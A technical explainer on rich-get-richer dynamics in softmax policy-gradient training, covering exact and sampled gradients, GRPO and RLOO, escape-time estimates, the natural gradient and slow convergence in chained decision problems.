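# Rich-get-richer dynamics in policy-gradient training

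## Policy gradients on a softmax policy

Rich-get-richer dynamics can occur in reinforcement learning when a model's common outputs gain probability faster than better but rarer ones. The effect arises in policy-gradient training, a family of methods in which a model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use these methods to train language models on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

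Policy-gradient training can take thousands of updates to move from a good answer to the best one. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) trained a model with three possible answers to a question, worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which it initially gave 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. Training first moved the model towards the 0.9 answer, and for a time the probability of the 1.0 answer fell. The model took more than 7,000 updates to move away from the 0.9 answer. Mei and colleagues computed every update exactly, using rewards that ranked the answers correctly, so neither sampling noise nor a misranked reward can explain the delay.

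### The one-step setting

Each of the three answers is an *output*, one complete thing that the model can produce. The *policy*, written π, is the probability distribution over outputs that the model samples from and that training changes, so π(a) is the current chance of output a. Behind each probability stands a *logit* θ(a), a score that can take any value, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

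π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ_b exp(θ(b))

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1,000 to every logit doesn't change any probability. Since an exponential is never zero, every output has a probability above zero.

Every output a has a *reward* r(a). The *expected reward* J is the current policy's average reward, J = Σ_a π(a) r(a), which training aims to raise. The *advantage* of an output is its reward minus that average, r(a) − J, so it changes as the policy changes, even though the reward is fixed. In the three-answer case, J starts at 0.149, so the answer with reward 0.9 starts with an advantage of 0.751. Once the model almost always gives the answer with reward 1.0, the 0.9 answer has an advantage of about −0.1.

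Theorists call a problem with one choice, one reward and no later consequences a *bandit*, after the slot machine. A language model writes an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), applying a softmax at every step. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) explains that the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. If the checker marks only the finished answer, the whole answer can therefore be treated as one choice, with one probability and one reward. For a fixed prompt, this makes the problem a bandit with an enormous number of possible outputs.

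*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) uses this setup, with a reward of 1 for a correct completion and 0 for a wrong one. Part of its analysis also groups all completions that follow the same line of reasoning and counts each group as one output. Other papers use smaller or larger units. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) simulates the choice of a single next token from a vocabulary of 30,715. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) treats an entire pattern of behaviour as one output, whose reward is its average score over the training tasks. The algebra below is the same for every choice of unit.

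The algebra assumes a *tabular softmax*, in which every output has its own logit that an update can change without affecting the others. A language model's answers share the same network weights, so an update that raises the probability of one answer also shifts many others, including answers to other prompts. The formulas therefore describe a bandit exactly but a language model only approximately, and the size of the error has to be measured empirically.

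### The exact gradient

Gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to how much J would rise if that logit rose slightly. For a tabular softmax Mei and colleagues give the result in one line:

∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a) · (r(a) − J)

Each update adds η times this quantity to θ(a), where η is the learning rate (0.4 in the run above). This is the *exact gradient*, which accounts for every output, whether or not it was sampled.

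The advantage, r(a) − J, determines the direction of the update. An output's logit rises if its reward is above the current average, J, and falls if its reward is below it. The other factor, π(a), scales the update by the output's current probability, which causes the rich-get-richer dynamic.

Raising the logit of output a by a tiny amount δ multiplies exp(θ(a)) by about 1 + δ. The output's probability grows in proportion to its current share, so an output with a small share gains little. The effect is the same as taking a total probability of π(a)δ from all outputs, in proportion to their shares, and moving it to a. The average reward for that probability changes from J to r(a), so the expected reward changes by π(a)δ(r(a) − J), which is the formula.

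A rare output gets a weak push because a small change to its logit would hardly change the current average reward. The gradient doesn't account for how high the average could climb after many such changes.

Mei and colleagues give a second example that shows the weakness clearly. Three outputs have rewards of 5, 4 and 4, and the best one is rare. If its probability is 2% and the others have 48% and 50%, the average reward is 4.02. The best output then has an advantage of 0.98, but its logit gets a push of only 0.0196, which is fifty times smaller. The other two logits get −0.0096 and −0.0100. (The pushes always sum to zero.) The policy moves towards the plainly better output, but very slowly.

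When competitors are unequal, a worse output can also get a larger push than a better one. Mei, Xiao and colleagues point out in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* that this happens whenever the worse output's higher probability more than makes up for its smaller advantage. At the start of the three-answer case, the 0.9 answer has five times the probability of the 1.0 answer and nearly the same advantage, so its push is more than four times as large.

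The factor π(a) comes from combining a softmax with an objective that averages rewards over what the policy currently produces, not from the softmax alone. Ordinary supervised training uses the same softmax but raises the logarithm of the target answer's probability, which cancels the factor. The gradient on the target's logit is then 1 − π(a), which is close to its maximum of 1 when the answer is rare. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) notes that when two answers both deserve reward, each answer's probability scales its update under a policy gradient but not under maximum likelihood.

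### Sampled gradients

Nobody can sum over every answer a language model might write. Training instead uses a *sampled gradient*, an estimate from a handful of *rollouts*, each one an output sampled from the policy. The step that makes this possible, which notes from Stanford University derive for the bandit, is to multiply and divide by π(a):

Σ_a r(a) ∇π(a) = Σ_a π(a) r(a) ∇ ln π(a)

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's samples, so a program can estimate it by sampling. The estimate doesn't need an explicit factor of π(a), because output a is already sampled with that probability.

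REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, is the plainest method of this kind. For n rollouts y₁, …, yₙ with rewards r₁, …, rₙ, the change in each logit is

Δθ(a) = (η/n) · Σᵢ (rᵢ − b) · (1{yᵢ = a} − π(a))

where 1{yᵢ = a} equals 1 if rollout i is output a and 0 otherwise. The number b is the *baseline*, subtracted from every reward before the update. If b does not depend on the rollout it applies to, it leaves the average update unchanged, and the usual reason to include one is to cut the noise. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, found that it does more than that.

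When an output is sampled, its logit moves by an amount proportional to 1 − π(a). *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) counts this as a strength, since a surprising success produces a large update. But an output with probability 1% is sampled only about once in a hundred draws, so its average push over many draws is still π(a)(r(a) − J).

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, takes the baseline from the group of rollouts itself. It compares each rollout with the mean of the others:

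Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(n−1)) · Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Lochab and colleagues credit to Shao and colleagues (2024), subtracts the mean m of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation s:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / (s + ε)

with ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In both methods Aᵢ takes the place of rᵢ − b in the REINFORCE update. GRPO also allows several updates from one batch of rollouts. It weights each rollout by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio so that it cannot pull the policy far from where the rollouts came from. On the first update the ratio is 1 and the clipping has no effect. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, notes that with one update per batch and no division by the standard deviation, GRPO is the same as RLOO up to the learning rate.

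This example compares the methods on a group of four rollouts. Answers A, B and C are worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy has reached probabilities of 5%, 25% and 70% for them, so its average reward is 0.345. Suppose the rollouts are one B and three Cs, which happens about a third of the time. The group mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation (dividing by four) is 0.346. For RLOO, the B rollout scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and each C rollout scores 0.1 minus the mean of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, or −0.267. The pushes below leave out the learning rate.

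| Method | Score of the B rollout | Score of each C rollout | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact gradient | (no rollouts) | (no rollouts) | +0.033 | +0.139 | −0.172 |
| REINFORCE, b = 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.015 | +0.150 | −0.135 |
| RLOO | +0.8 | −0.267 | 0 | +0.200 | −0.200 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.433 | −0.433 |

The column for A contains zeros because an output that isn't sampled gets no push in RLOO or GRPO. The scores within a group sum to zero, so the −π(a) terms cancel and the push on an output is its share of the rollouts times its score. Geodesic describes this as the sampled proportion replacing the probability. Under this policy, 81% of groups of four don't include A, and in those groups A's logit stays the same while B's rises. REINFORCE without a baseline is slightly worse for A, because it lowers A's logit when A isn't sampled.

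In the remaining groups, A gets a large push (0.225 under RLOO if it is sampled with three C's). Averaged over all possible groups, the REINFORCE and RLOO updates exactly match the top row of the table. The average GRPO update differs slightly because its divisor changes from group to group. If all four rewards are equal, RLOO and GRPO produce no update.

### Names for the effect

Researchers have found this behaviour several times, usually giving it a new name. In 2019, Choshen and colleagues described a "peakiness effect" in machine translation, in which the tokens that start out most probable gain probability early in training, even when they are not the most rewarding.

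Two terms from 2020 describe different effects. Mei and colleagues introduced "softmax gravity well" for the way exact gradients draw a policy towards a nearly deterministic but inferior choice and then slow its progress near there. Chung and colleagues coined "committal behaviour" for an effect of sampling. With a low baseline, an update tends to raise the probability of whatever the policy has just sampled, good or bad.

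More names for these dynamics appeared in 2026. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call the exact-gradient mechanism "self-trapping". Lochab and colleagues use "self-reinforcing collapse" for the case in which several answers are equally correct and training concentrates on a few of them. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that among equally good options, the one that starts ahead keeps increasing its relative lead, a result they named "amplification".

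Geodesic, which studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes its alignment afterwards, uses the term "rich-get-richer". It is the loosest of these names and the most useful. Geodesic applies it to both tied and unequal rewards, and to both sampled and exact gradients. The same factor π(a), or its sampled counterpart, drives the dynamics in all of these cases.

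## How probability multiplies the advantage

We have to convert the logit updates into changes in probability to tell whether a better output is becoming more common, either overall or relative to a worse one.

### Two rate equations

The advantage of action a is A(a) = r(a) − J. If the learning rate is small enough, we can treat training as continuous, with time t equal to the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. Under the exact gradient, the logit of each action a then changes at the rate π(a)A(a).

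The ratio of two probabilities is the easier case. The softmax divides both by the same total, which cancels, so ln(π(i)/π(j)) is simply θ(i) − θ(j). Its rate of change is the difference between the two pushes:

d/dt ln(π(i)/π(j)) = π(i)A(i) − π(j)A(j)

Output i becomes more probable relative to output j whenever i's push is larger than j's. The equation also holds for a single update of any size if the right-hand side is multiplied by the learning rate.

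A single probability depends on every logit. When the logits move, ln π(a) changes by the change in θ(a) minus the change in the logarithm of the softmax's total. For small moves, that second change is the average of all the logit changes, weighted by probability. This gives

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) · [π(a)A(a) − Σ_b π(b)²A(b)]

The sum is the average push. Probability is squared in the sum because it appears once in the push and again as the weight in the average. An output becomes more common if its push is above this average and rarer if its push is below it. So an above-average reward always raises an output's logit but may not raise its probability.

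### Losing ground and losing probability

Call the best output 1 and a worse output that competes with it 2, the rival. The best output loses ground to the rival when the rival's push is larger. If the rival's advantage is positive, this means

π(2)/π(1) > A(1)/A(2)

A rival output gains ground on the best output only if the ratio of the rival's probability to the best output's is larger than the ratio of the best output's advantage to the rival's. The ratio of advantages is always above 1, so the best output never loses ground to a less likely output.

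The best output's own probability falls under a stricter condition:

π(1)A(1) < Σ_b π(b)²A(b)

If the best output's push is below average, some other output must have a larger push. So whenever the best output's probability falls, it also falls relative to the probability of some other output. The reverse isn't true, because the best output's probability can fall relative to another output's while both rise at the expense of a third.

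With only two outputs, neither condition can hold. The average reward J lies between the two rewards, so the better output has a positive advantage and the worse one a negative advantage. Writing Δ for the reward gap r(1) − r(2), the pushes are +π(1)π(2)Δ and −π(1)π(2)Δ, and the second rate equation reduces to

dπ(1)/dt = 2π(1)²π(2)²Δ

This is always positive, though it is tiny when the better output is rare.

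Crowding out therefore needs a third output, worse than the rival. Its job in the algebra is to pull the average reward down far enough that the rival's advantage is positive. For three outputs in order of reward,

A(2) = π(3)(r(2) − r(3)) − π(1)(r(1) − r(2))

The first term is the rival's gain from comparison with the worst output, and the second is its loss from comparison with the best. While the policy mostly produces the worst output, both good outputs look like large improvements, and the gradient favours the more common one.

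### The three-output example in numbers

Mei and colleagues also ran the opening example, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, after swapping the initial probabilities of the two good outputs. Starting from (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. From the original start, it needed more than 7,000 updates just to move away from the 0.9 output.

The table gives the pushes and the rates of change at both starts and at two other policies, before multiplying by the learning rate.

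| Policy (best, rival, worst) | Push on best | Push on rival | Change in best's probability | Change in rival's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good start: (0.05, 0.01, 0.94) | +0.0424 | +0.0075 | +0.0043 | +0.0005 |
| Bad start: (0.01, 0.05, 0.94) | +0.0085 | +0.0376 | +0.0005 | +0.0039 |
| (0.02, 0.78, 0.20) | +0.0052 | +0.1232 | −0.0013 | +0.0411 |
| (0.02, 0.978, 0.002) | +0.0020 | −0.0004 | +0.00005 | −0.00004 |

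At the bad start, the rival is 5 times as probable as the best output, while the best output's advantage is only 1.13 times the rival's (0.851 against 0.751). The best output therefore falls further behind the rival, even though its own probability is rising. Both probabilities rise because the worst output, with 94% of the probability and a negative push, brings the average push down to −0.041, well below the push on either good output. The rival's probability rises about eight times as fast as the best output's. A factor of five comes from the π(a) in front of the bracket, and the rest comes from the rival's larger push inside it.

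By the third row, the rival has taken most of the worst output's probability. The best output still has the highest advantage, 0.258 against the rival's 0.158, and its logit is still increasing. But the rival now accounts for most of the average push, which has risen to +0.071. The best output's push is only 0.005, far below that average, so its probability falls.

In the last row, the best output stays at 2% and the worst output drops from 20% to 0.2%. The average reward is now just above 0.9, so the rival's advantage has turned slightly negative. The best output's probability is rising again, but very slowly, at about a tenth of its rate at the bad start.

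Mei and colleagues found the same effect in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, using three outputs with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. Among policies that almost always choose the 0.9 output, they found a region where following the exact gradient lowers the probability of the best output.

### How the best output recovers

Near the rival's corner, the two conditions come to almost the same thing. The rival's probability is close to 1, so its push is nearly the average push, and the best output's probability falls for as long as it is losing ground. Substituting the advantages into the second rate equation and dropping the smallest terms gives

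dπ(1)/dt ≈ π(1) · [2π(1)(r(1) − r(2)) − π(3)(r(2) − r(3))]

In the example, the bracket is 0.2π(1) − 0.8π(3), so the best output's probability falls until it is four times the worst output's, and then rises. It can start rising while it is still below the rival's. The best output's advantage is always positive and the worst output's is always negative, so the ratio of the best output's probability to the worst's rises throughout training and must eventually reach four.

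Under the rate equations, the best output's probability climbs from 1% at the bad start to about 3% in the first 40 updates, then falls to just under 0.4% around update 2,000. It equals the rival's probability after roughly 7,600 updates. Mei and colleagues describe the probability as decreasing at first, which leaves out the brief initial rise.

Most of the delay comes after the worst output has nearly gone, when the problem is close to the two-output case and the best output gains probability at a rate of 2π(1)²π(2)²Δ. With a learning rate of 0.4, that is about 0.00013 percentage points per update when the best output's probability is 0.4%, and half a percentage point when it is 50%. The probability therefore stays nearly flat for a long time, then rises from 10% to 90% in only about 330 updates. The delay is longer when the best output starts rarer or the reward gap is smaller.

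Barzdukas and colleagues found a change of variables that makes both the loss and the recovery easier to follow. They replace each logit by its reciprocal exponential, v(a) = exp(−θ(a)), which is large when an output is rare. If Z is the softmax's total, Σ_b exp(θ(b)), the new variable changes at the rate

dv(a)/dt = −(r(a) − J)/Z

The output's own probability has dropped out. Subtracting the equations for two outputs also removes J, which leaves

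v(1) − v(2) = (starting difference) − (r(1) − r(2)) · I(t)

where I(t) is the total of 1/Z accumulated since the start. I(t) works like a clock that never runs backwards, though it can run very slowly. So the difference between v(1) and v(2) starts shrinking at once, even if the best output is losing ground in probability.

If we scale the logits at the bad start so that each v is one over the output's probability, then v(1) is 100 and v(2) is 20, a difference of 80 and a ratio of 5. When the clock reaches 30, the values are about 80.2 and 3.2. The difference has fallen to 77, but the ratio, which determines the two outputs' relative probabilities, has risen to 25. The difference reaches zero when the clock reaches 800, and the best output then takes the lead.

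Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the clock, the accumulated total of 1/Z, grows without limit. If it stayed finite, Z could grow at most in proportion to time, but then the total of 1/Z would be infinite, which is a contradiction. The probability of every output with less than the highest reward therefore tends to zero. This means that in a tabular softmax with exact gradients, crowding out can delay learning but cannot permanently prevent it.

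### Starts from which the best output never falls

The good start avoids the delay because the best output gets the largest push from the first update. For three outputs, multiplying out the advantages shows that this is the case exactly when

2(r(1) − r(2))/π(3) + (r(1) − r(3))/π(2) ≥ (r(2) − r(3))/π(1)

Once a policy satisfies this condition, it goes on satisfying it. Mei and colleagues prove this for any number of outputs by comparing the best output with each competitor in turn. If the best output is at least as likely as the competitor, it has both the higher probability and the higher advantage, so it gets the larger push and stays ahead. If it is less likely, its push is at least as large exactly when

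r(1) − r(j) ≥ (1 − π(1)/π(j)) · (r(1) − J)

The left-hand side is fixed. On the right, the first factor shrinks as the best output becomes more probable relative to the competitor, and the second shrinks as the average reward rises. Both happen at every update, so the inequality can't fail later. The proof needs rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate small enough that the average reward never falls. Mei and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.4. An output with the largest push has an above-average push, so its probability can only rise.

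Their Lemma 6 gives a simpler test for three outputs, which amounts to keeping only the first term of the three-output condition:

π(1)/π(3) ≥ (r(2) − r(3)) / (2(r(1) − r(2)))

In the example the threshold is 4, the same ratio at which the best output turns round near the rival's corner. Since the ratio of best to worst never falls, a policy that passes this test can't later fail it. With more outputs, the lemma requires the best output to pass a similar test against every output of intermediate reward i:

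π(1) ≥ Σ_{j≠1,i} π(j)(r(i) − r(j)) / (2(r(1) − r(i)))

These tests are sufficient but not necessary. The good start fails Lemma 6, with a ratio of only 0.05 between the best and worst outputs. It is still safe because the second term in the full condition is large when the rival is rare. With these rewards, that term alone is enough to keep the best output safe whenever that output is at least 0.89 times as likely as the rival, however common the worst output is.

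If training starts from a uniform policy, which gives each of K outputs a probability of 1/K, the best output's probability never drops below 1/K, whatever the rewards are. This is because the probabilities are equal at the start, so outputs with higher rewards get larger pushes. Mei and colleagues use this lower bound to show that after t updates the policy's average reward is within 5K²/t of the best possible.

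*A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems* (Walton, 2020) gives a continuous-time argument for the same kind of bound. The average reward J rises at a rate equal to the sum of the squared pushes. That sum is at least the square of the best output's own push, which is π(1) times the shortfall r(1) − J. The shortfall therefore shrinks at a rate of at least π(1)² times the square of the shortfall, and if training starts from a uniform policy, 1/K can replace π(1) in this bound. Walton calls the resulting dependence on K very pessimistic, because the best output's probability rises from 1/K towards 1 during training.

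Even so, the uniform start is of limited help for language models. With the vocabulary of 30,715 tokens that Choshen and colleagues simulated, the guarantee of 5K²/t is uninformative for more than four billion updates. A pretrained model also starts far from uniform, since pretraining has made some answers much more likely than others. Mei and colleagues add that a uniform start isn't enough when the gradients are noisy estimates.

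### The natural policy gradient

The natural policy gradient changes the update rather than the starting point. Ordinary gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how far the logits move, but the same movement can change the policy a lot if the affected outputs are common and hardly at all if they are rare. The natural gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly changes in the logits affect the distribution.

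For a tabular softmax the correction is simple. F has π(a) − π(a)² on the diagonal and −π(a)π(b) elsewhere, and multiplying it by the list of rewards gives the ordinary gradient, π(a)(r(a) − J). Undoing that multiplication gives back the rewards themselves, up to a constant added to every logit, which has no effect on the policy. (Strictly, F has no inverse, because it can't detect such a constant, so the calculation uses a pseudoinverse.) Choosing the constant to be −J gives

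dθ(a)/dt = r(a) − J

The push is now the advantage alone, and the log-ratio of two outputs changes at the rate

d/dt ln(π(i)/π(j)) = r(i) − r(j)

The ratio of a better output's probability to a worse one's always grows, whatever the starting probabilities, at a relative rate that depends only on the difference between their rewards. The second rate equation also simplifies to dπ(a)/dt = π(a)A(a), because the average push is now the average advantage, which is always zero. The best output's advantage is never negative, so its probability never falls.

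This last equation is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, which describes a population where strategies spread if they earn more than the average payoff. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) credits Srinivasan and colleagues with comparing policy gradients with the replicator equation in two-player games, and Bernasconi and colleagues with formally establishing the connection. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) compare the ordinary policy gradient with the replicator equation and attribute the gradient's slower learning to its extra factor of π(a).

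In the three-output example, the natural gradient would take the best output past the rival after about 40 updates from the bad start, compared with about 7,600 for the ordinary gradient. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the natural gradient takes much larger steps at the same learning rate. Its first push on the best output is 0.851, instead of 0.0085. But raising the ordinary gradient's learning rate would scale both pushes equally, so the direction of the first update wouldn't change and the best output would still fall further behind the rival.

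Hennes and colleagues use a game of matching pennies to show how much the factor can matter. The learner wins a round by making the same choice as its opponent, which plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner sees the reward of every action, so there is no sampling noise. They compare the ordinary policy gradient with Hedge, an algorithm whose updates match the exact natural gradient here, and measure *regret*, the reward lost relative to the best fixed choice. With two actions, the policy gradient's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they add a third action that always loses, the policy gradient's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while Hedge's stays constant.

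The cause in this game is a change in the rewards, not a competing action with a positive advantage. By the time the opponent switches, the learner rarely plays tails, so the policy gradient raises the logit for tails very slowly. The losing action is also rare by then, so its logit hardly falls, and Hennes and colleagues find that this leaves more probability on heads for longer. Hedge doesn't scale its updates by the action's probability, so it adapts without this slowdown. This benefit depends on seeing every action's reward, and sampling can undo it.

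## How long a worse output can hold the lead under exact gradients

With a tabular softmax and exact gradients, training always converges to the best output. Agarwal and colleagues proved this in 2019 for any starting policy, and the clock argument of Barzdukas and colleagues gives the same result for a single decision. Mei and colleagues showed in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that after t updates, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant divided by t. The constant depends on the rewards and the starting policy, and can be so large that the guarantee has little practical value.

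### The constant in the guarantee

The proof rests on how much a single update achieves. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.4, each update raises the average reward J by at least a fifth of the gradient's squared length. As in Walton's argument, the gradient's length is at least the size of the push on the best output:

‖∇J‖ ≥ π(1) · (r(1) − J)

This bound is a type of Łojasiewicz inequality. The usual version has a fixed positive number in place of π(1), so the slope can vanish only where the shortfall r(1) − J is zero, and gradient ascent can't stall on a plateau far below the maximum. With π(1), the minimum slope the bound guarantees for a given shortfall shrinks as the best output becomes rarer, which is why Mei and colleagues call their version "non-uniform".

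A better proof couldn't remove the factor, because the gradient can shrink even when the policy gets no closer to the optimum. In the example with rewards of 5, 4 and 4, when the best output's probability drops from 2% to 1%, the gradient's length halves, from 0.024 to 0.012, while the shortfall rises slightly, from 0.98 to 0.99.

Let c be the lowest probability that the best output ever has during training, and δ the shortfall. Each update then reduces δ by at least c²δ²/5, which means that 1/δ rises by at least c²/5. After t updates,

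δ ≤ 5/(c²t)

(The paper's main theorem gives the bound as 1/(c²t), without the 5 in its Lemma 4.) We know c is above zero because the best output's probability is positive at every update and, by Agarwal and colleagues' theorem, tends to 1. But this argument doesn't give a value for c, and Mei and colleagues note that calculating one from the rewards and the starting policy is generally difficult.

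In the three-output example from the bad start, c is just under 0.004. The bound guarantees a shortfall of 0.05 only after more than six million updates, but the policy reaches it in about 7,600. The bound is far too loose here, although it correctly reflects the cause of the delay.

Mei and colleagues also prove that, for learning rates up to 1, the shortfall is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the reward gap between the best output and the second best. The 1/t rate therefore can't be improved, but the constants in the two bounds are far apart. In the three-output example, the constant is about 0.0017 in the lower bound and more than 300,000 in the upper bound. They leave closing the gap between these constants as an open problem.

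### The escape time

We can get a much sharper estimate for the stage that causes most of the delay, when only the best output and one rival still matter. If the best output has probability p, the rate equation for two outputs is

dp/dt = 2Δp²(1 − p)²

While p is small, the last factor is close to 1 and 1/p falls at a steady rate of 2Δ. Starting from p₀, it has to fall from 1/p₀ to a small number, which takes a time of about

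1/(2Δp₀)

This is the escape time, measured in updates multiplied by the learning rate. Halving the reward gap doubles it, and so does halving the starting probability. The exact time for p to reach one half is

(1/(2Δ)) · [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)]

Under the natural gradient, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) rises at a constant rate Δ, so the same climb takes ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)/Δ, or about ln(1/p₀)/Δ for a rare output. The table gives both times for a reward gap of 0.1.

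| Starting probability of the best output | Time to reach 50%, ordinary gradient | Time to reach 50%, natural gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 66 | 22 |
| 1% | 541 | 46 |
| 0.1% | 5,064 | 69 |
| 0.0001% | about 5 million | 138 |

At a learning rate of 0.4, the 5,064 time units in the third row are about 12,700 updates. The two methods take steps of different sizes, so the trend down the table matters more than any single row. Making the best output a thousand times rarer multiplies the ordinary gradient's time by about a thousand but adds only 69 units to the natural gradient's.

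Under the ordinary gradient, the first doubling of p takes half of the escape time. From a start of 0.1%, the best output needs about 2,500 time units to reach 0.2%, and the average reward rises by only 0.0001 in that time. The reward curve would look flat, and an observer might reasonably conclude that training had finished.

After the escape, the shortfall settles to about 1/(2t), whatever Δ and p₀ were, with t now counted from the moment p passed one half. So in the two-output case, the starting policy matters almost entirely because it affects the escape time.

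For problems with more outputs, p₀ should be the best output's probability once the others have almost disappeared, which may be well below its probability at the start of training. Even then, the formula can underestimate the escape time. In the three-output example, the best output's probability falls to a low of about 0.4%, which gives an escape time of roughly 3,100 updates, but escape takes about 5,600 updates from that point. The worst output still has some probability then, and its decline is still adding to the rival's share.

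A long delay doesn't require a single dominant rival. If all the worse outputs have the same reward, the best output's probability grows at the rate

dp/dt = Δp² · [(1 − p)² + Σ_j π(j)²]

where the sum runs over the worse outputs. With one worse output, this is the same equation as before. With many equally likely ones, the sum is close to zero and the best output takes about twice as long to escape.

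### A lower bound and the experiments behind it

In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei and colleagues prove that delays of this size can occur at any learning rate up to 1. They count a policy as having escaped once its shortfall stays below 0.9Δ. For each learning rate, they show that there is a starting policy from which this takes at least

C/(Δ · p₀)

updates, where C is a positive constant and p₀ is the best output's starting probability. The threshold makes little difference to the result. With two outputs, the policy escapes when the best output reaches 10%, and from a start of 0.1% that takes up nearly 99% of the time needed to reach 50%.

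The theorem is about the worst starting policies, so a rare best output and a small reward gap don't always cause a long delay. From the good start in the three-output example, the rival never has much probability. The best output mainly has to take probability from the output with reward 0.1, so the relevant reward gap is 0.9 instead of 0.1.

Mei and colleagues tested the dependence on p₀ by giving one output a reward of b + Δ and all the others a reward of b. As they made the best output rarer at the start, the escape time grew in proportion to 1/p₀, as the formula predicts, with the slope on a log-log plot approaching −1. In another run with five outputs, the policy approached several inferior outputs in turn, and the reward stalled near each one. The total delay can therefore be the sum of several escape times.

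Mei and colleagues also checked how often bad starts occur by training 20 bandits with six outputs each, drawing both the rewards and the starting policies at random. Each run used exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.4 for 30,000 updates. They called a start "good" if the best output had reached a probability of 99% by the end. The good runs approached the best reward quickly, while the bad ones stayed near an inferior output, with the best output's probability close to zero. When the researchers continued the bad runs, these also reached 99%, but took many orders of magnitude longer.

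This experiment varies the rewards and the starting policy together, so it can't separate their effects. But a tiny reward gap alone is unlikely to explain many of the failures. When training starts from an even split between two outputs, 30,000 updates are enough to reach 99% for any gap above about 0.005, and the top two of six random rewards are rarely closer than that.

A larger learning rate makes a tiny push bigger, but Mei and colleagues report that neither large learning rates nor dividing the gradient by its length works well, even in simple bandits. Neither changes the direction of the update, so it still favours the worse output.

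Large steps can also make the delay much longer. From the bad start in the three-output example, the best output overtakes the rival after roughly a dozen updates at a learning rate of 100. At a learning rate of 1,000, the first update alone cuts the best output's probability to about 5 in 100 trillion, and recovery would take around 100 billion more updates. The learning rate at which steps become too large depends on rewards and probabilities that the developer usually doesn't know. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves that training a bandit policy with sampled gradients almost surely reaches the best output at any constant learning rate, but this doesn't rule out a very long wait.

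### Delays that compound over a chain of decisions

A Markov decision process, or MDP, models a task in which each choice affects the next. Each state offers a choice of actions, and each action earns a reward and leads to another state. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step before it arrives. Rewards much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away hardly count, so theorists call this number the effective horizon. It is 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

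In a tabular softmax for an MDP, every action in every state has its own logit. The push on action a in state s is

(1/(1 − γ)) · d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a)

where π(a|s) is the action's probability in that state and d(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends there. Rarely visited states therefore learn slowly. The advantage A(s, a) is now the total discounted reward expected after taking the action, minus the state's current average. It depends on what the policy will do later, so an action that is best in the long run can have a negative advantage today.

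The convergence theorem still holds if training sometimes begins in every state. Mei and colleagues prove a 1/t rate here too, where c is the lowest probability that the best action has in any state at any time. They include the condition because, if the task consists of several unconnected bandits and training never begins in one of them, the gradient for that bandit is zero and its policy never improves.

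*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs an MDP in which c is extremely small, even though training starts in every state equally often and the initial policy is uniform. Its main part is a chain of states, numbered from 1, whose length is proportional to the effective horizon.

In states 1 and 2, the policy faces an easy choice between a reward of nearly 1 and a reward of nearly −1. Each state has many identical copies, so each copy gets only a small share of the visits. With S states in total in the MDP and a learning rate of η, the policy needs about S/η updates to learn these decisions.

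Every later state s offers three actions:

- *Continue* earns nothing immediately and leads towards state s − 1. On the way, the policy gets another opportunity to stop for a reward of about a half.
- *Stop* ends the episode with a reward of about a half.
- *Gamble* pays slightly less than stopping and usually ends the episode too, but has a small chance of leading towards state s − 2.

The best policy always continues until it reaches state 2, which is worth nearly 1. But continuing pays off only if the policy already makes good choices further down the chain. Suppose that state s − 2 needs T updates to learn. Training at state s then goes through three stages:

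1. During the first T updates, continuing is the worst of the three actions, because it leads to states where the policy earns about a half at most, and earns it later. Its probability falls to around 1/T or less, while stopping becomes the favourite.
2. Once state s − 2 has learned to continue, gambling has a higher expected reward than stopping, because its small chance of success now leads to a reward of nearly 1. The policy shifts from stopping to gambling. Continuing remains unattractive until state s − 1 has improved as well.
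3. Continuing eventually becomes the best action, but gambling now has nearly all the probability, and the probability of continuing is around 1/T^1.5. As in a bandit, the time needed to recover is inversely proportional to this probability, so state s needs on the order of T^1.5 updates.

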